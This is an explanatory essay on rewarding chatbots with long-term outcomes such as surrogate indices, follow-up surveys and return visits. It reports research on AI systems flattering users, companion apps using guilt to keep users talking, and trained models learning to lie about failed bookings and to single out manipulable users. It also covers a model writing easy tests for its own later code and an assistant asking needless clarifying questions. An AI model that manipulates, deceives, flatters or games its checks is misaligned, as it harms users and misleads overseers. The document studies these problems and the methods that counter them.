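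In the coding example, suppose the new version also hides error messages. Users see fewer problems on the first day and complain less, but the hidden errors cause failures later. If old and new records are otherwise comparable, the error in the prediction is the effect that bypasses the early measurements:

True effect = effect predicted by the index + effect through other routes

If the hidden errors reduce 30-day success by 4 points, the true effect is 2.6 − 4 = −1.4 points, and a developer who relied on the index would adopt a harmful change.

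Hidden differences between users can cause a similar error. Skilled programmers may keep more of the assistant's edits and also repair them before they fail. An edit's survival through the first day would then appear to help more than it does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects, and that short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls. Statisticians are working on corrections, including the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026).

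Experience at large online platforms suggests that early results rarely mislead this badly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that an effect seldom switches between positive and negative over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the benefit of running more tests outweighs the greater reliability of waiting.

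The exceptions are relevant to chatbots, because many involve the quality of what people see. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months. These companies also usually define long-term success as use or revenue, which can rise without users being better off.

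A surrogate is more likely to fail in training than in an ordinary product test. In a product test, people usually propose a change for some other reason and then measure its early effects. Training generates thousands of small changes and keeps those that raise the surrogate index, so it tends to find changes that raise the index without improving the outcome. One of Sigerson's participants described a simple case in which people do the same. A company finds that people who are active on day 7 are often still active on day 60, so it sends everybody a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as well as it did in the old data.

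*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a more encouraging result from using a surrogate index to decide how to treat different customers. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing treatments by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between decisions based on the index and decisions based on actual long-term results had low statistical power. A targeting rule also only chooses who receives an existing treatment, whereas a language model can produce behaviour that nobody had seen when the index was built.

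Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least a few long experiments to check any surrogate. A company training a chatbot could keep a random group of users on one version for a month or more and compare their real outcomes with the surrogate's predictions. This would show whether the surrogate still predicted those outcomes, though it would be too slow to supply a reward every five hours. The company would have to repeat the check as the model changed, because a surrogate that worked for last year's answers may not work for newer ones.

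### Scoring the whole conversation

Training can also look further ahead without leaving the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a response according to how the rest of the conversation goes. For each possible response, a language model plays the user and continues the exchange for a few turns. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

Conversation score = success at the task − penalty for length + score for engagement

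A program or another language model compares the final work with a known solution to judge success. The length penalty reflects how much the user has to read and write, and a language model scores engagement.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. This answer scores higher on immediate helpfulness because it looks complete, but Wu and colleagues' reward is higher for a response that first asks what the user needs, since the question leads to correct code two turns later.

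They trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over their best comparison model. For their main version, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of coding solutions that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time.

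Like Composer, the model trained to look ahead asked unnecessary questions. On questions that Wu and colleagues had not used in training, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. It also asked for clarification in about 28% of cases where the question was already clear, up from about 10%.

The participants rated the assistant every three turns and again at the end of the session, but nobody checked whether the personal statement they had written won them a place or a job. The training reward also covers only the simulated conversation, and measuring success requires a reference answer. Mathematics problems come with one, but nobody can write down the correct ending to a conversation about whether to leave a partner. A score for the whole conversation can therefore show that an assistant wasted the user's next ten minutes, but not that sensible-sounding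 advice turned out to be bad when the user followed it.

### A mode judged on regret and progress

In a position paper, Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider of large language models offer a widely accessible, opt-in mode that is trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Providers would measure, among other things, whether users regret their decisions and whether they make progress towards their goals. They would still use ordinary preference training for coding, summaries and similar work. Anderson and colleagues do not test such a mode.

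In one of its examples, a user repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, even though no single reply deserves a low score.

Anderson and colleagues suggest asking willing users for follow-ups days or weeks later. Providers would first use the replies to evaluate the mode, and train on them only after checking that they measured the right thing. Established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale could help, as could questions about the particular decision.

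The cheapest proposed training signal is a score for individual replies, based on behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty or consider another person's view. These scores are surrogates too, so researchers would have to check them against real outcomes. The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out for the user, which avoids having to decide which reply was responsible.

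A middle option is to use a model that predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Potential-based shaping can then reward each reply for the change in the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance that the user will have no regrets starts at 0.5, falls to 0.4 after one reply, and rises to 0.7 after a flattering one. These replies receive rewards of −0.1 and +0.3. If the user later reports regret, which scores 0, the last step receives 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, and the total is −0.5. That total equals the real outcome minus the starting prediction, so a reply that wrongly raises the prediction gains nothing overall. But if the user never reports back and the provider leaves out the last step, nothing offsets the 0.3 for the flattering reply.

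Missing replies can therefore make training favour the worse advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of users regret following version A's advice, but only 10% of them answer the follow-up, compared with 30% of A's other users. Among 1,000 users of A, 30 report regret and 210 report none, a regret rate of 12.5%. Only 20% of version B's users regret following its advice, but they are all equally likely to answer, so its measured rate is 20%. Training on the replies would favour A. Composer benefited from a similar gap in the data when it made broken tool calls. Cursor could safely count every broken call as a failure, but a provider cannot assume that every user who doesn't reply is unhappy.

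The follow-ups would also require a company to connect a user's later life with an earlier, often intimate, conversation. Anderson and colleagues accept that this could encourage intrusive data collection, and that the replies may be sparse and biased. They answer that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect users' lives without anyone checking how. They call for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible and protect privacy. This is a good argument for using follow-ups to evaluate a model, but a weaker one for training on them, because training would push the model to exploit any bias in who replies.

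Even if users' replies were complete and honest, a provider would need a comparison group, like the one that discussed hobbies in Luettgau and colleagues' experiment. The provider could randomly assign willing users to the new mode or the ordinary one and send both groups the same questions.

Critics may also object that a company should not decide what is good for its users. Someone who wants to give up a secure job to paint may not welcome an assistant trained to prevent regret. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them as a coach. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement briefly, based on the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch the mode off. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want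 these audited too.

Measuring users' progress towards their own goals is less paternalistic than scoring everyone on one scale of well-being, but sometimes the goal itself is misguided. A user who wrongly believes that colleagues are spying on him may report excellent progress in collecting evidence against them.

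## Using return visits as a reward

Few users answer follow-up surveys, but a company doesn't need a survey to see who came back. It could reward its chatbot each time a user returned within a week, much as a garage earns more when a customer comes back. This would improve on thumbs ratings if people mostly return to chatbots that have helped them.

A short formula shows when it would work. Let q be the share of conversations that help the user, a the chance that a user returns after a helpful conversation, and b the chance that a user returns after an unhelpful one. Then:

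Return rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b = b + q × (a − b)

Better answers raise the return rate only if satisfied users are more likely to return than dissatisfied ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of an online shop's satisfied customers return and 20% of its dissatisfied ones do. If the shop goes from satisfying half of its customers to satisfying 80%, its return rate rises from 40% to 52%. The two percentages may be reversed for people worried about a quarrel with a friend, because they have no reason to come back once the worry is settled. The same improvement would then cut the return rate from 40% to 28%.

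A chatbot can also raise a and b without helping anyone more often, for instance by making people feel admired.

### What silent buyers revealed on eBay

In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) found that the average eBay seller had 99.3% positive feedback and the median seller had 100%. Many unhappy buyers left no feedback, so Nosko and Tadelis divided each seller's positive ratings by all sales instead of by all ratings. Under this measure, a sale without feedback lowered the seller's score.

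Suppose two hypothetical sellers each have 1,000 sales. The first has 800 positive ratings and 8 negative ones, and the second has 500 positive and 5 negative. Both have 99% positive feedback by the usual method, but the new measure gives the first seller 80% and the second 50%. The average eBay seller scored 64% on the new measure.

Buyers might leave no rating just because they are busy, so Nosko and Tadelis looked at what buyers did next. People who had bought from low-scoring sellers were less likely to buy anything on eBay again. In an experiment, eBay then changed its search results for some buyers to favour high-scoring sellers, and those buyers were more likely to return.

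On eBay, the late signal of whether buyers returned corrected the ratings. A buyer who opens a parcel can usually see what is wrong with the contents, and can easily shop elsewhere next time. The loss also fell on eBay as a whole, because a buyer might leave the site after one bad experience and never meet its honest sellers. eBay had a reason to prevent this that individual sellers largely lacked.

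eBay did not pay sellers for bringing buyers back. Nosko and Tadelis used return visits to check a measure of quality, and sellers could not see their own scores. Had sellers known about the measure, they could have pestered satisfied buyers for feedback. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using return visits to audit a rating than for using them as a reward.

### Why Google showed fewer ads

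Showing more ads on a search results page earns more money today, but people who keep clicking on bad ads may learn to ignore all ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning.

An ordinary A/B test mixes two effects, because a group that sees more ads has more to click on but may also be growing tired of ads. The researchers separated these effects by adding a final period in which both groups saw the same number of ads. Any difference in how readily people clicked during that period had to come from their earlier experience.

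This method gives no result until the treatment ends, often after several months. To measure the effect sooner, Google also showed the new version to a second group, chosen afresh each day from people who otherwise saw the old version. Both groups saw the new version on any given day, but only the first had been seeing it for weeks, so the difference in their behavior showed what people had learned so far.

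In tests of ten changes to the ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new steady level, roughly along the curve:

Learned effect after t days = final effect × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the speed of learning, which was similar for all ten changes. If half of the learning took 30 days (an invented figure), a two-week test would detect only about 28% of the total learning.

The same three researchers report in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that the learning depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the page each ad led to. Google gave quality more weight in its ad auction and, over two years, cut ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

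The researchers worked on Google's search ads and measured people's willingness to click on more of them, not whether people came back to Google or were better off. This measure still contained information that an immediate click lacked, because people had seen what earlier ads led to. Google's interests also happened to align with its users', since annoyed users clicked less.

Google used these results much as eBay used return visits. It ran a small number of long studies, built a simple model of what drove the learning, and used it to judge new changes. Each study usually took about three months and supplied one data point, so the researchers had what they call "extremely small data". They also found the effects of changes to the look of the page much harder to predict than those of changes to the ads, and a chatbot's behaviour can vary in far more ways than the page or the ads.

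### Flattery that people want more of

Flattery may teach people to come back, unlike bad ads, which taught them to stay away. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified or to one instructed to treat it as unjustified. In a separate experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from an online forum and read one AI response to it.

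The table gives the estimated difference between the flattering and critical versions, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants reported | Imagined conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| They had been in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| They intended to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| The AI's response was good | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| They would use the AI for similar questions again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

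People also trusted the flattering version more, and they called it objective about as often as others called the critical version objective. A company that rewarded its model for return visits would probably make the same mistake here as one that used immediate ratings. The user leaves pleased and comes back after the next quarrel, while the friend who never got an apology has no way to complain. California's emissions garages faced a similar incentive, since drivers went back to those that passed their cars.

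The experiments have two important limits. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did. They also compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to call the user's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the preference for flattery may just reflect how unpleasant the other chatbot was. More people might have said they would return to a candid chatbot that criticised them only when it had grounds.

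It is also uncertain whether flattery made people's decisions worse when they discussed their own conflicts. For the imagined conflicts, the researchers chose cases in which forum readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts in this way, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants, and again finds that flattery made people less willing to repair a relationship.

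### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Companies sometimes measure engagement by session length instead of return visits. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers said goodbye 200 times on each of six apps, after a few messages written by GPT-4o. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity, pressure or similar tactics to keep the user there. The sixth, a wellness app run by a public benefit company, never did.

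The audit does not show where the behaviour came from. Developers may have designed it, training may have favoured it, or a character may have been playing a possessive role that users enjoy. But the apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so most developers have a reason to keep it.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five kinds of reply on 1,161 people who had just chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an invented app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines both experiments.

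| Reply to the user's goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protesting that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
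| Pleading that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking for longer, but the researchers found no sign that enjoyment was the reason. They read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Some people stayed only to be polite, yet all of these conversations would count as successes if success were measured by session length.

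Measuring whether users return over several months might correct part of the error. People who read replies in which the chatbot pleaded, complained or described grabbing the user's arm were much more inclined to stop using the app. But hinting that the chatbot had something else to say prolonged conversations the most and did not make people more likely to say they would leave. A company that trained its chatbot on both session length and retention would probably keep the hint and drop the pleading.

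This conclusion depends on what people said after reading one exchange. Someone who hears a promising hint every evening but never learns anything interesting might eventually stop using the app, or might stay up later using it.

### What developers say about retention

In August 2025, three months after its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether users had done what they came to do. But it also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". It announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

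Judging a chatbot by return visits instead of session length would remove the reward for delaying a goodbye. But OpenAI's reasoning depends on people coming back because the product was useful, and Cheng's participants wanted to come back to a chatbot that had told them they were right. It is unclear from the statement whether return rates affected training or only product decisions.

That November, however, the New York Times reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that users in the A/B tests of the sycophantic update had been more likely to return every day. The article drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI therefore had data on return visits as well as immediate thumbs ratings before the launch, and both favoured the worse model. According to the newspaper, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that a safer version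 was not connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Business Insider's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* (2025) reported that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message users first, following up on earlier conversations. Retention was listed as an aim in the documents it described. A message asking how a job interview went could be welcome, and the reply could provide later evidence of whether the chatbot's help worked. But such messages also make return visits a poorer measure of quality, because some people will come back only to answer them.

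None of these accounts describes a company directly rewarding individual answers for later return visits. Choosing between a few finished models by their return rates shapes behaviour much less than training on those rates would. Even so, it apparently helped a flattering model pass OpenAI's tests.

### Heavy use in a four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people, whom researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

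In the revised paper, they report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. An early draft had described modest advantages for voice. So the experiment gives little reason to believe that a friendly voice or personal conversation was generally harmful over four weeks, or that either did much good.

People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and showed more signs of dependence and problematic use. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use, so people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot for company, or heavy use may have kept them away from their friends. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make the same point about a user who becomes more isolated, where the assistant may be a cause, a response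 or both. They also cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

Whichever explanation is right, a company that counted daily use as success would have scored conversations with the participants who were doing worst the highest. The trial cannot show what rewarding return visits would do, because none of the versions it compared had been trained for retention. It also had no group without a chatbot.

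### Rewarding a system for changing its user

If the training reward includes a user's visits over the following week, an AI system can gain by changing the user in ways that make them more likely to return. A reward that covers only a single answer doesn't create this incentive, because it doesn't depend on what the user does later.

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot every evening whether her colleagues dislike her. A candid answer suggests that she talk to one of them, scores 0.7 for immediate quality and leads to four more visits that month. Another answer agrees that other people are hard to read and invites her to check with the chatbot first. It scores 0.5 and leads to twelve visits. If each visit adds w to the reward, the totals are:

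Candid answer = 0.7 + 4w

Answer that encourages dependence = 0.5 + 12w

The second answer earns the higher reward once w exceeds 0.025. These figures are invented, but the problem does not depend on them. The eight extra visits come from a loss of confidence that the answer helped cause, yet they raise its reward as if they were evidence of quality. Li and colleagues warn against treating repeated choices as a fixed preference, because earlier exposure may have shaped them.

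A system trained on immediate ratings may also change its users, but training will not specifically favour answers that change them in ways that increase later rewards. This is the main safety argument for keeping the horizon short.

However, a short horizon is not enough to prevent manipulation. Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, in tasks such as booking travel and giving emotional support. Some models learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to encourage a user's harmful habits. When only 2% of users would reward manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else.

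The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find people who respond well to manipulation, if they exist. It cannot show how many real people would respond that way, because the researchers built the vulnerable users to do so. Using other AI models to filter out bad answers helped in some tasks, but in others the training produced subtler manipulation. The reward in these tasks was simulated approval during conversations. Rewarding a system when users return the next month would give it more ways to influence the same person, and more time to do it.

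### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to look ahead without paying a system for what later happens. *MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the sum of current and later rewards is high:

Ordinary target = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of the action, given before its consequences:

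MONA target = r₀ + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer can consider the distant future when deciding what to approve, but the system being trained gets no extra reward if its action later leads to a high score in a way the overseer did not foresee.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, later success with the program also counted toward the reward for the tests, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depended on whether the overseer thought they were good, so the model had no incentive to make its later work easier. Farquhar and colleagues found similar differences in two other small environments.

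For the woman who worries about her colleagues, the overseer could approve the suggestion that she talk to one of them because it will probably help. Her later visits would not change the chatbot's reward, whether the suggestion works and she stops visiting or the other answer brings her back every night.

But the overseer is forecasting, like InstructGPT's contractors, and can be wrong in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not stop a system from fooling the overseer within a single step. MONA also loses some performance, because a system cannot learn a good long-term strategy whose first step looks bad to the overseer. Simulated consequences like those used in RLHS might help the overseer judge, as long as the final verdict does not come from a simulated user whom the chatbot has already won over.

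Training on real late outcomes can catch bad advice that every overseer would have approved, but it also rewards the assistant for influencing the person who supplies the outcome. Training on approval removes that reward but doesn't correct the overseer's mistakes. The risk of rewarding influence is smaller when the outcome depends on something other than the user's state of mind. For example, a bad edit will still crash a program even if the programmer kept it because she trusted the assistant too much.

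A company could use late outcomes to improve its overseers instead of rewarding the system for each one. For example, it might find that people who followed a certain kind of career advice often regretted it, and tell its overseers to stop approving that advice. People would have to examine such lessons before using them. If the company just trained an automatic overseer to predict who would return, approval would become a forecast of return visits, and rewarding the system for approval would bring back the incentive to change the user.

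### Telling dependence from benefit

A useful tool and a harmful habit can produce the same return rate. People depend on their glasses because they see badly without them, and opticians don't consider this a failure. To find out whether its users are returning to a useful tool or a harmful habit, a company needs to measure something that differs between the two.

The company could start with Google's design by randomly assigning willing users to two versions of its chatbot for three months, then giving both groups the same version. A lasting difference in return visits would show that the earlier version had changed people's habits or expectations, but not whether the change was good for them. The further checks below combine ideas from the research described so far, and each needs a randomly chosen comparison group.

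| Check | Signs of benefit | Signs of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users to do a task without the chatbot | They do at least as well as people who never had it | They do worse than people who never had it |
| Look at why users return | They bring new problems | They ask for the same reassurance again |
| Measure contact with friends and family | It is steady or rises | It falls |
| Show users how the advice turned out, then offer a choice of versions | They choose the same version again | Many switch |

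The first check needs a comparison group that never used the chatbot, because almost anyone does worse on the day they lose a helpful tool. Bastani's experiment included such a group, so the lower exam marks after practice with the ordinary chatbot were a sign of harm, not just of lost help.

Anderson and colleagues suggest watching for users who repeatedly ask for reassurance or rely on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. The chatbot would then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. A company could easily justify this to users, but it would probably reduce return visits, so a company that also rewarded retention would be training the chatbot not to do it.

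Averages can conceal serious harm to a few people. If a new version lowered the well-being of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Analyzing people who seem vulnerable separately would require far fewer participants, but Li and colleagues warn that badly designed subgroup comparisons produce unreliable results. The company would have to choose the subgroups before seeing the data, and they might not include the 2% of users the system had learned to single out.
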